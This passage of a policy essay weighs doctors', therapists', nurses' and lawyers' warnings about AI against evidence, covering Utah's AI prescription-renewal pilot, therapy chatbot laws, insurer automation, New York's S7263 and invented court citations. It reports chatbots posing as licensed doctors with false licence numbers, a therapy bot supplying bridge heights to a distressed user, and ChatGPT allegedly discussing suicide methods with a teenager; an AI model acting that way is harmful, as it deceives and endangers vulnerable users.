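Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and they judged each one on information the AI had gathered. Suppose the chatbot fails to ask an elderly man on blood pressure tablets whether he has been falling. The doctor sees a clean history and approves the renewal, which is then counted as agreement between the doctor and the AI, although both have missed the problem. A better test would have another doctor interview the same patients without seeing the AI's notes.

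The sample is also small, with 250 patients planned for the first phase. If none of them comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of patients). In Chan and Chen's emergency department study, nurse practitioners caused one extra preventable admission for every 400 patients, or 0.25%. A harm that rare would more likely than not be absent from a sample of 250.

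Since doctors could stop a bad renewal before the patient took the drug, the absence of incidents is little evidence of how the AI would perform without them. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare describes the next phase as a check on 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review the contract requires.

Evidence of benefit is also lacking. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that obstacles to getting a prescription account for about 30% of the problem. Even if both numbers are right, the state does not yet have robust evidence that Doctronic's patients take their medicines more reliably. The company also cites a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI and human clinicians chose matching treatment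 plans 99.2% of the time, but Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote that study, and urgent care is different work from renewing a prescription for a chronic illness.

The critics won changes to Utah's pilot even though it was not suspended. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reported Mello's complaint that Utah had planned no independent evaluation. The state has since started one. It has also tightened the requirements on health records, removed one drug from the list and set up a working group with the board. It now wants the board's help with about 40 further proposals.

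### Who came to the board's support

In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use without doctors. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed research on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly refuses renewals or treats some groups of patients worse. All of these questions could be answered in a trial, so the requests follow from a concern for safety.

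The same letter also calls for "appropriate physician oversight" even after such research has shown the system to be safe. Occasional audits would be sensible. But if the phrase means that a doctor must approve each renewal, no amount of evidence could remove the requirement, and the dispute is then about who has the authority to approve renewals.

The college also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. This is a fair criticism of Utah's figures, because the reviewing doctors may have agreed with the AI too easily. But if doctors tend to do that, the college's own remedy, required human review, also provides less safety than it seems to.

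Public Citizen, the consumer group that counted AI lobbyists, also called for a suspension. It doesn't earn fees from prescriptions, so its support suggests that the worry isn't just a pretext for protecting doctors' incomes, though it does campaign for stricter regulation of AI. It objected that most of the evidence came from simulations and from companies' own papers. It also warned that doctors who rely on AI may lose their skills, and an earlier study of colonoscopies had provided some evidence for this. Less persuasively, it told the state to defer to the medical board on questions of medical practice. The board has relevant expertise, but deferring to it would leave the decision with members of the profession that the pilot may displace.

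One pharmacist told Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, that the patient's usual prescriber might not find out that the AI had renewed a prescription. That is a real safety problem, but an automatic message could easily fix it. He also hoped that pharmacists would get at least as much power to renew prescriptions as the AI, since they can see more of what the patient is taking. He may well be right, but he is also asking for more authority for his own profession.

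### The AMA's rules on who checks the AI

The AMA's position has mostly been that AI should help doctors, not replace them. In its 2026 survey, 81% of doctors reported using AI in their work, about double the share in 2023, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*.

*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution by one member, reprints the AMA's main policies. In 2018 the AMA committed to promoting well-designed, clinically validated AI and to involving practising doctors in building it. In 2019 it supported paying for AI that had good clinical evidence and complied with state licensing laws. It said that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for the systems' failures, which protects both patients and doctors. It also wanted payment to depend on "alignment with clinical decision-making that is familiar to physicians".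 That condition would count against a system that made better decisions in an unfamiliar way.

A later AMA policy requires "qualified human intervention points" in any clinical decision that AI influences. It defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Requiring the ability to provide the service is a reasonable safety rule, because someone who can't do a task will struggle to spot a mistake in it. But requiring a physician's license goes further than safety demands. A nurse practitioner in Utah may renew a blood pressure prescription alone, but isn't qualified under this definition to check an AI's renewal of it.

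Doctors have some evidence for a narrower rule. Chan and Chen found that doctors did better than nurse practitioners with difficult emergency cases, so it may make sense to reserve the review of difficult cases for doctors. The AMA's policy already recommends involving a doctor earlier where the risk to patients is greater, but it doesn't allow anyone else to do the review where the risk is small.

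The value of a review also depends on its cost. If a doctor paid $150 an hour spends two minutes on each renewal, each review costs $5. In Utah's data, 3% of the AI's recommended renewals failed to satisfy either doctor, so the reviews would cost about $170 for each doubtful renewal they caught. That would be very good value if those renewals were dangerous, but much less so if most of them carried the mild risks that the state described. Patients who can't afford the extra cost might also go without their renewals.

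In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch, a doctor in private practice, proposed that the American Medical Association (AMA) draft laws to stop AI from substituting for a doctor in prescribing or managing care. Her resolution cites the Utah pilot and the Cicero Institute's model bill. It was a member's proposal, not AMA policy, but the AMA moved in a similar direction that year. In June its delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors and never decide on its own. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". This is a prediction about what AI can do, and whether it holds probably differs between renewing a prescription and treating a patient with several serious illnesses.

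The American Medical Association (AMA) followed this in August with a framework that keeps doctors central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). In October it published another, on AI agents, under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*, Becker's Hospital Review). That is a good standard, but in November the AMA announced a new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

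The two positions are compatible if AI can earn some authority without a licence. States may have good reasons to deny licences to software, since a disciplinary board can't usefully suspend or shame it. But a flat rule against licensing AI applies however well the AI performs, so better evidence wouldn't change it. If states take the same view of any system that works alone, the October standard will have little effect.

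### Therapy chatbots

Therapists can point to much more serious harm than anyone has found in Utah's pilot. They have also won stricter laws.

Illinois passed the best-known of these laws in August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but not to make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many therapists, backed the bill.

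Other states have mostly chosen milder rules. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Utah allows therapy chatbots that make the proper disclosures. In April 2026 Tennessee and Idaho prohibited chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, a rule similar to California's AB 489.

Chatbots posing as licensed clinicians are a real problem. Pennsylvania has sued over a chatbot that gave out a false licence number. Anyone can check such a number by looking it up, and giving a false one would be deceptive even if the chatbot's advice were excellent. Stopping impostors serves psychologists' commercial interests, but it also benefits their patients.

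The American Psychological Association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, also gave federal regulators a broader warning in early 2025 that chatbots posing as therapists tend to reinforce what users already believe, where a good therapist would challenge it. Moore and colleagues (2025), a group led from Stanford, tested this kind of failure by telling several chatbots that the user had just lost a job and wanted to know which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. One therapy chatbot offered sympathy and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

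Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in 2025, and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

These cases are strong evidence that dangerous failures happen, but they don't show how often, or whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large and troubled, some people would die even if every reply were perfect. Others may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call someone, but nobody has properly counted either group.

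An older case shows that a warning can be both self-interested and right. In 2023, soon after its helpline staff voted to unionize, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced that it would close the telephone helpline and rely partly on a chatbot called Tessa. The helpline workers, who had jobs to protect, said that a chatbot was no substitute for them. Within days the charity took Tessa offline because the chatbot had been giving users weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders.

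Purpose-built systems have had better results in trials. Heinz and colleagues (2025), at Dartmouth College, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31% in those with anxiety, considerably more than on the waiting list. This contradicts the view that software can't help people with real mental illness.

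But the trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, and 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under supervision, which people using an app on their own usually don't have.

Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot with human therapists in a trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety fell by 45–50% in the group that saw a therapist three times a week, and by 30–35% in the group that used the chatbot. Therapists would have predicted that result, but the chatbot still helped a fair amount, and few people anywhere can get three hours of therapy a week.

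A 2026 trial of ordinary medical advice, published in *Nature Medicine*, suggests why testing a chatbot on its own can mislead. Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. The AI models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than those who used a search engine or another method of their choice. Users left out important details or misunderstood the replies. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions, but the trial supports doctors who warn that answering medical questions correctly isn't the same as helping a patient.

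The Illinois law fits this evidence badly. A company that offers something like Therabot as treatment would break the law, even if trials showed that it worked. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot without claiming that it provides therapy probably wouldn't, although chatbots of that sort were involved in the deaths. The makers of Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in Illinois and made the same complaint in a message to them. They were right about this gap in the law, although they stood to gain from repeal.

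A less restrictive law would require every chatbot to detect signs of a crisis and direct the user to human help, and would let companies advertise a chatbot as treatment once it has passed a trial. It would cover the general-purpose products that Illinois left out. It would also give therapists less protection from competition by cheap, effective chatbots.

### Nurses and staffing

National Nurses United, a union, has campaigned against hospitals' use of AI under the slogan "Trust nurses, not AI". Its members protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco in April 2024. In the union's 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Among nurses whose hospitals used software to score how ill patients were, 69% said the scores differed from their own assessments. A union's survey on a subject it campaigns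 about will tend to attract unhappy members, and a difference between a nurse's assessment and the software's score doesn't show which was right.

Independent studies of hospital software have found both failures and benefits. Wong and colleagues (2021) examined a widely used tool from Epic, a medical records company, meant to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. These results support nurses' complaints about useless alarms. But Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that deaths from sepsis fell by 17% after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a newer system that sent its warnings to nurses. The study compared the same departments before and after the change, so other improvements may account for part of the fall.

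Neither result settles the argument about staffing. Suppose software saves each of 12 nurses an hour of paperwork in a 12-hour shift. The hospital could let all 12 spend the extra hour with patients, or do the same work with 11 nurses. Hospitals have a financial reason to choose 11, and some companies have encouraged them to. Hippocratic AI, which makes automated assistants that phone patients, used to advertise them at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a nurse.

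Nurses' interest in staffing levels largely overlaps with patients' interests. Aiken and colleagues (2002) found that in Pennsylvania hospitals, each extra surgical patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days. The study compared different hospitals, and the better-staffed ones may have been better in other ways, but it makes nurses' fear that AI-related staffing cuts would harm patients plausible. Nurses lack evidence that hospitals have made such cuts and that patients suffered as a result. A hospital could provide that evidence by publishing its staffing levels and death rates before and after it installs an AI system.

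### Insurers and California's SB 1120

Doctors and many of their patients want the same thing from insurers. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation, the patient isn't treated and the surgeon loses the fee.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer may use AI to help process requests, but only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The software must also use the patient's own medical history rather than rely only on group data. The California Medical Association sponsored this bill and later sponsored AB 489. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a similar policy against letting AI replace a doctor's review of coverage decisions.

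The warning behind the law has reasonable support. A 2024 report by the Democratic staff of a U.S. Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating its reviews. The timing doesn't prove that automation caused the rise. Across Medicare's private plans in 2022, patients or their doctors appealed only about 10% of refusals but won more than 80% of the appeals. People mostly appeal when they have a strong case, so the typical refusal was probably more justified than that figure suggests, but many refusals were clearly wrong.

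The law also restricts less than the AMA's general rule on AI. It requires a person to be involved only when a request might be refused, and professionals other than doctors can make the refusal if they are competent to judge the case. A computer can still approve a request in seconds, so patients don't have to wait for a doctor to approve undisputed requests.

Doctors' and patients' interests conflict over unnecessary care. A surgeon earns a fee for an unnecessary operation, while the patient bears the risk and the insurer's other customers share the cost through higher premiums. Insurers are right that somebody has to be able to refuse payment, but they also keep the money when they refuse too often.

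Requiring a professional, rather than software, to refuse insurance claims may not achieve much on its own. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged them. ProPublica calculated that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna replied that the process covered cheap, routine tests and did not stop anyone from getting care.

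## Are lawyers' warnings about AI supported by the evidence?

Lawyers warn that chatbots invent court cases and give people confident, wrong advice about their rights. Both things happen, and judges have documented invented citations in well over a thousand American cases. But lawyers filed many of those citations, and poor Americans with a legal problem usually have no lawyer to consult instead of a chatbot. The evidence supports rules against fake lawyers and careless filings much better than it supports stopping chatbots from giving legal advice.

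### How the rules on practising law reach software

Every American state reserves the practice of law for licensed lawyers, but few define it precisely. Courts often ask whether someone applied legal knowledge to another person's particular circumstances. Under that test, publishing a book that explains how eviction works is usually legal, but a neighbour who reads your eviction notice and tells you how to answer it may be breaking the law. Quicken Family Lawyer and LegalZoom fell between the two, which is partly why they ended up in court. A chatbot is closer to the neighbour, because it can read the notice, ask about the rent and draft a reply.

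Lawyers also have unusual control over these rules. State legislatures write most of the law on who may practise medicine, but state supreme courts generally claim the power to decide who may practise law, as part of running the courts. They usually adapt model rules written by the American Bar Association and often leave enforcement to a state bar or a committee of lawyers.

Competitors who write the rules for their own market normally risk breaking antitrust law, as a 2015 ruling against North Carolina's dental board showed. But the U.S. Supreme Court has held since the 1970s that antitrust law doesn't apply to a state supreme court's own rules for lawyers, because the court acts as the state. Judges don't compete with lawyers for clients, but nearly everyone involved in making these rules trained as a lawyer, and people who can't afford a lawyer rarely take part.

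New York is a partial exception because its ban on unlicensed practice is in a statute, which legislators can change or extend.

### New York's S7263

State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. Its companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), contains the original wording. Under that wording, a company could not let its chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlawful practice if a person gave it. The rule covered law and more than a dozen other licensed fields, including medicine, pharmacy and architecture. Anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and a company that broke the rule wilfully would also pay the plaintiff's legal fees. A company could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

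Suppose a tenant in Queens asks a chatbot whether an eviction notice is valid. The chatbot states that it is an AI, then tells him that the notice is defective and he can ignore it. He could sue for damages if that advice is wrong and he loses his apartment, but he would have none to claim if it is right. The company that runs the chatbot can't tell in advance which answers are wrong, so its safest course would be to have the chatbot tell every tenant to see a lawyer.

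In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) described a narrower aim, under which people could still get general information and advice from a chatbot that didn't present itself as a licensed professional. In City & State's *Don’t let AI chatbots pretend to be doctors and lawyers* (2026), she cited a Washington television station's test of Character.AI, in which the chatbot claimed to be a licensed doctor and gave a real California doctor's licence number despite an on-screen disclaimer. That explains why she didn't want disclaimers to protect companies.

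The original bill didn't require any false claim of that kind, though. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) quotes the bill's official justification, which was that it "ensures professional advice is provided only by human professionals". This justification describes the original text more accurately than Gonzalez's public statements did.

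The magazine Reason called the bill protectionist in *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*. It reported that Gonzalez had described her wider package of AI bills as protecting the workforce, and that the head of the state's trade union federation supported the package, saying that AI should not replace jobs. One co-sponsor had proposed charging employers for workers displaced by AI. These statements and proposals suggest concern about jobs in general, but none shows that lawyers asked for this bill.

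The public record does not show that the bar wrote Gonzalez's bill. The New York State Bar Association's AI committee issued its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) nine months after Gonzalez introduced the bill, and the memorandum states that the committee does not speak for the whole association. The committee supported the bill but had "significant concerns" about covering so many professions at once. It wanted separate rules for each profession, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at risk, and noted that other states had often begun with mental health.

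That request is more cautious than one would expect from a profession trying only to keep out a rival. But the committee was apparently comfortable with a broad ban on legal advice from machines. It proposed no change to the words "substantive response, information, or advice", and one of its edits would have widened the definition of a chatbot.

Business groups opposed the bill. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* accepted the aim of stopping impersonation and asked for a bill limited to that. It also pointed out that the text could apply to a lawyer's own use of AI to analyse cases. The *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) from CTA, a trade group for more than 1,200 technology companies, warned that a chatbot might no longer be able to summarise a lease clause. It also complained that people could sue without showing actual harm, which appears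 to conflict with the bill's text, since that let them recover only actual damages.

The most detailed objections to the drafting came from Oliver Roberts, who runs an AI company and helps lead a law firm's AI practice. In Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), he pointed out that New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice applies only to a "natural person", so a court would have to imagine that the chatbot was human and ask whether that human had broken the law. The bill also didn't define "substantive" or "permit", so a company could not know whether it would be liable for one bad answer that got past reasonable safeguards.

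Roberts also objected that the bill exempted developers who license their technology to others. If a bank's website used OpenAI's model, the bank would be liable for bad advice even though OpenAI has much more control over how the model behaves. He overstated the exemption by citing ChatGPT as an example, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and would be liable for it.

Legislators then brought the bill much closer to what Gonzalez had described. The New York State Assembly rewrote its version first. The Senate's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), now forbids a company to "knowingly" let a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. A company isn't liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards. The bill no longer allows private lawsuits, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. Companies still can't use disclaimers as a defence.

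The new version would give lawyers much less protection from competition, since an honest chatbot could advise the tenant in Queens. The bill has not become law. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263*, the Senate sent it back to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 without a recorded floor vote, and Newsday (2026) reported that the legislature adjourned for the year that day. Bills from this two-year session expire at the end of December, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in 2027.

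### The federal CHATBOT Act

Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the *CHATBOT Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in March 2026. The bill targeted false claims from the start and covers health care, law, finance and accounting.

| | S7263 (original) | S7263 (May 2026) | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Advice reserved for licensed people | Knowingly allowing impersonation | Implying a licence or a licensed person's review |
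| Who can sue | People harmed | Attorney general | Federal Trade Commission, states, people harmed |
| What they can get | Actual damages, plus legal fees if wilful | Up to $15,000 a day | For people harmed, their losses or up to $5,000 a violation, plus legal fees |

The federal bill also has drafting problems. It defines "imply" to include "authoritative and conclusive" advice of a kind that usually comes only from a professional, so a chatbot that told the Queens tenant flatly that his notice was invalid might break the rule without mentioning a licence. The bill joins its two prohibitions with "and". A court could read this narrowly, as requiring both a false claim to hold a licence and a false claim of human review, although Mullin's summary treats them as separate offences.

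*Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors, Lawyers* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026) lists the bill's supporters, including the American Psychological Association, a healthcare union and several consumer groups. It names no bar association, but it does name the American Association for Justice, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people. These lawyers gain if chatbots cause harm and the law lets people sue over it, unlike lawyers who draft wills, who gain if chatbots stop giving legal advice.

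The bill was still in a House committee with no action after its referral, according to Modern Action.

### Invented citations in court

A language model writes text that resembles its training data, and legal citations have a regular form, with two names, a volume number, a court and a year. A model can therefore produce a perfect-looking citation to a case that never existed. If nobody checks the citation before filing, the other side pays a lawyer to search for the case, and a judge may throw out the argument or even rely on the fake citation.

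Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main database of such cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 American cases in it at the start of June 2026. About 60% involved people who represented themselves and 40% involved lawyers. On 12 October the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 1,492, of which 587 named a lawyer. The total rose by about 100 cases a month between the two counts.

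These figures have no reliable denominator, because we don't know how many filings used AI successfully. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, but AI-detection software makes mistakes. Charlotin notes that the database doesn't track every fake citation, so it misses those that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may also come from judges looking harder for fake citations.

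The database can't show who is more careless, either. Suppose that people without lawyers made 100,000 filings with AI and 900 contained invented cases, while lawyers made 300,000 and 600 contained them. The split would be 60/40, as in Charlotin's data, but the rate would be 0.9% for people without lawyers and 0.2% for lawyers. If the two totals were reversed, the rate would be 0.3% for people without lawyers and twice that for lawyers.

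Even without data on how often lawyers make these errors, the known cases count against a common remedy, which is to require that a lawyer review AI output. Hundreds of lawyers signed documents citing cases that did not exist, although they had legal training, access to databases, and a licence to lose. A review requirement would help only if the lawyer actually checked the output. In a 2025 analysis for Stanford CIS, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that most of those lawyers worked alone or in small firms.

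Pfefferkorn was more sympathetic to people without lawyers. She wrote that since most Americans can't afford legal representation, it is "no wonder" that they depend on cheap AI tools, and called it a scandal that the tools had failed so many of them (quoted in Willison, 2025). By March 2026, judges had fined at least 24 of these litigants, with the largest penalty exceeding $66,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Charlotin told Bloomberg that invented citations were often only one factor in the fines, because many of these people also had a history of abusing the courts.

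Employers' lawyers also complained in Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* that workers without lawyers use AI to file huge numbers of documents, which makes lawsuits longer and settlements more expensive. Longer lawsuits are a real burden. But settlements could rise either because employers are paying to end worthless claims or because workers with good claims no longer give up, and lawyers defending employers have little reason to distinguish between the two.

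### How often legal AI is wrong

Tests of legal AI become outdated quickly. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that leading commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. People still cite those rates in arguments about AI, but companies have since replaced the products tested.

By October 2025, ChatGPT had scored 80% on a legal research test run by the evaluation company Vals AI, and lawyers had scored 71% on the same questions. *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, published by the law firm DK Law, reports these figures and argues that the remaining errors have become more dangerous because people stop checking fluent answers. That is plausible, but court cases involving AI errors could also be rising simply because more people use AI. Current models are considerably stronger than those in the test.

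A good score on research questions doesn't show that a tenant will get good advice. The test questions already contain the relevant facts, but a tenant may not know that the date on the envelope matters. In the British medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots did far worse than the same chatbots working alone, and something similar could easily happen with legal problems.

People may also trust AI legal advice too much. Schneiders and colleagues (2025), at British universities, showed people legal advice written by lawyers or by ChatGPT. Those who weren't told the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, although in another experiment people could tell the two apart somewhat better than chance. This supports lawyers' worry about confident wrong answers, though the same willingness to act would be helpful when the answers are right.

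### The cases against DoNotPay and OpenAI

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In February 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

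The FTC punished DoNotPay for an untested advertising claim, as it might punish a seller of diet pills, and didn't have to decide whether the company had practised law. A company that ran a proper test and passed could legally make the same claim, but passing would not give it a licence to practise law.

The lawsuit *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT then encouraged her to challenge the settlement and helped her write the legal documents. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that she allegedly filed 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements.

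The insurer sued OpenAI in Chicago in March 2026. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). The case was still pending on 9 October. Kalish notes that the insurer relied on an Illinois law from the mid-1800s about unlicensed people, although a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services seems a better fit.

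If the allegations are true, Dela Torre got bad advice from a chatbot after a lawyer had given her the right answer. A chatbot that agrees with a user who wants to keep litigating can leave them worse off than if they had no help. But the party seeking damages is her opponent, an insurer. Rules on unauthorised practice exist mainly to protect clients, and an insurer benefits when people with claims against it, including valid ones, have less help.

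### When there is no lawyer

In its 2022 survey, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got too little help or none with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. In 2020 the Pew Charitable Trusts reported that fewer than 10% of people sued over debts had a lawyer, while nearly all the companies suing them did. Where data were available, more than 70% of these cases ended in a default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded.

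Suppose a chatbot gets 50 people with a good defence to a debt claim to respond to lawsuits they would otherwise have ignored and lost, but misleads 10 of them so badly that they lose anyway. Those 10 are worse off than if they had had a lawyer who would have won all 50 cases, but the other 40 keep money they would have lost without help. The benefit over no help is smaller if bad advice leaves some people worse off than ignoring the lawsuit would have, for example by persuading them to reject a good settlement.

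Controlled studies show that AI can improve legal work, but mostly when trained people use it. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 127 law students to complete legal tasks with a reasoning model from OpenAI, with a specialised legal tool, or without AI. Both systems made students much more productive on most tasks and often improved the quality of their work. The OpenAI model invented some material, while students with the legal tool made about as many such errors as those without AI, which suggests that connecting a model to real legal sources helps prevent them.

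In a field study by Chien and Kim (2024), legal aid workers used AI tools for two months, and about 90% of those who reported back said the tools made them more productive. If legal aid offices can help more people with the same staff, some people who would otherwise get no help will benefit. But the workers judged their own productivity, and the study didn't track what happened to their clients. There is much less evidence on outcomes for ordinary people who use chatbots on their own.

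Some evidence from real customers comes from Utah, where the Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services in 2020. The court waived rules that stop non-lawyers from owning law firms or giving some kinds of legal help, and it required participating companies to report the services they provided and the complaints they received. In the early years, the programme recorded roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services.

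That is reassuring about the companies that took part, but it doesn't establish that software is safe, because most of these companies still relied on lawyers to provide the services. Customers also may not notice a legal mistake for years, and nobody collected the same figures from ordinary law firms for comparison. The court has since tightened the conditions for entry, which makes the sandbox less useful for testing bolder ideas.

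### Upsolve and advice from volunteers

Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train people who aren't lawyers, including a pastor named John Udo-Okon, to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt-collection lawsuits. They would mainly explain how to fill in a simple form responding to the lawsuit. New York law makes it a crime for non-lawyers to give this advice, so Upsolve sued the state's attorney general in 2022, arguing that the ban violated its right to free speech.

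A trial judge agreed and let the programme go ahead. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that order in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), holding that the judge had applied too strict a test to the law. Judge Kaplan (2026), who then took over the case, dismissed it in March. Bloomberg Government's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he found the state has a substantial interest in protecting people from incompetent or unethical representation, and that its rules are narrow enough.

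Upsolve's lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2026) objected that under this ruling no evidence could ever show that a law like New York's restricts too much speech. According to Shapiro, in *Upsolve v. James*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case and it is now back at the appeal court, where the main question is whether the state must produce evidence that the advice would harm anyone. The libertarian Cato Institute also filed a brief for Upsolve that June (Berry and Greenberg, 2026, in *Upsolve v. James*). All three organisations campaign against licensing laws of this kind, but their complaint about evidence is a good one, because Kaplan decided what the Constitution permits without hearing evidence on whether trained volunteers do the job well.

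Some evidence comes from Britain, where non-lawyers have long been allowed to give much of this advice. Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003) compared publicly funded lawyers and non-lawyers in England and Wales and found that the non-lawyers generally did better work. Specialising in one kind of problem predicted quality better than being a qualified lawyer did. Upsolve's volunteers would have much less experience than those British advisers, but their task would be much narrower.

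Lawyers have little income to lose from Upsolve, since its advice is free and most of the people it would help can't afford a lawyer. But New York's ban covers both free and paid advice, and it has no exception for work that lawyers weren't doing. Chatbots face the same problem on a far larger scale.

### Remedies that match the harms

Courts can deal with invented citations without deciding who may give legal advice. Some already require people to certify that they have checked their filings, while others ban AI altogether. A ban also takes away help with tasks AI does well, such as explaining a form or organising a timeline, and people without lawyers would miss this most. Courts could go further than certification and check every citation against a database when a document arrives, rejecting any that match no real case. This would catch mistakes by both lawyers and non-lawyers. It wouldn't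 show whether a filing describes a real case correctly, so someone would still have to read the case.

The amended S7263 includes a rule against fake credentials, which is an appropriate response to that problem. People could still ask chatbots legal questions, but the bill would not address bad advice from a chatbot that discloses that it is a machine.

A company could be liable for that advice if its failure to take reasonable care caused someone to lose money. A court could ask whether the company had tested its chatbot on common problems such as eviction and debt, and whether it warned users about deadlines. This standard is more demanding than a disclaimer, but it gives the company a reason to improve its legal answers, whereas the original S7263 encouraged it to stop answering legal questions. LegalZoom accepted liability for its documents in North Carolina and stayed in business.

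Some legal mistakes cause harm that compensation can't undo. Someone who accepts the wrong plea bargain may go to prison, and someone who misses an asylum deadline may be deported. Lawyers have a much stronger argument for requiring a human lawyer in these cases than for help with a debt form. But the requirement would protect people who can't afford a lawyer only if someone else paid for one.

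## Are teachers' warnings about AI supported by the evidence?

Teachers warn that pupils who use chatbots will stop thinking for themselves, and that schools will use AI to manage with fewer teachers. Good studies support the first warning, at least for students who let a chatbot do their work. Researchers have hardly tested whether children learn less when AI takes over a teacher's job, though people often cite the studies of student chatbot use as evidence on that question too.

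### What teachers have at stake

Most American teachers work for public school districts, which pay them on a fixed scale according to experience and qualifications. Unlike a lawyer, who loses a fee when a client gets a free will from a chatbot, a teacher earns the same when a child gets free help with fractions.

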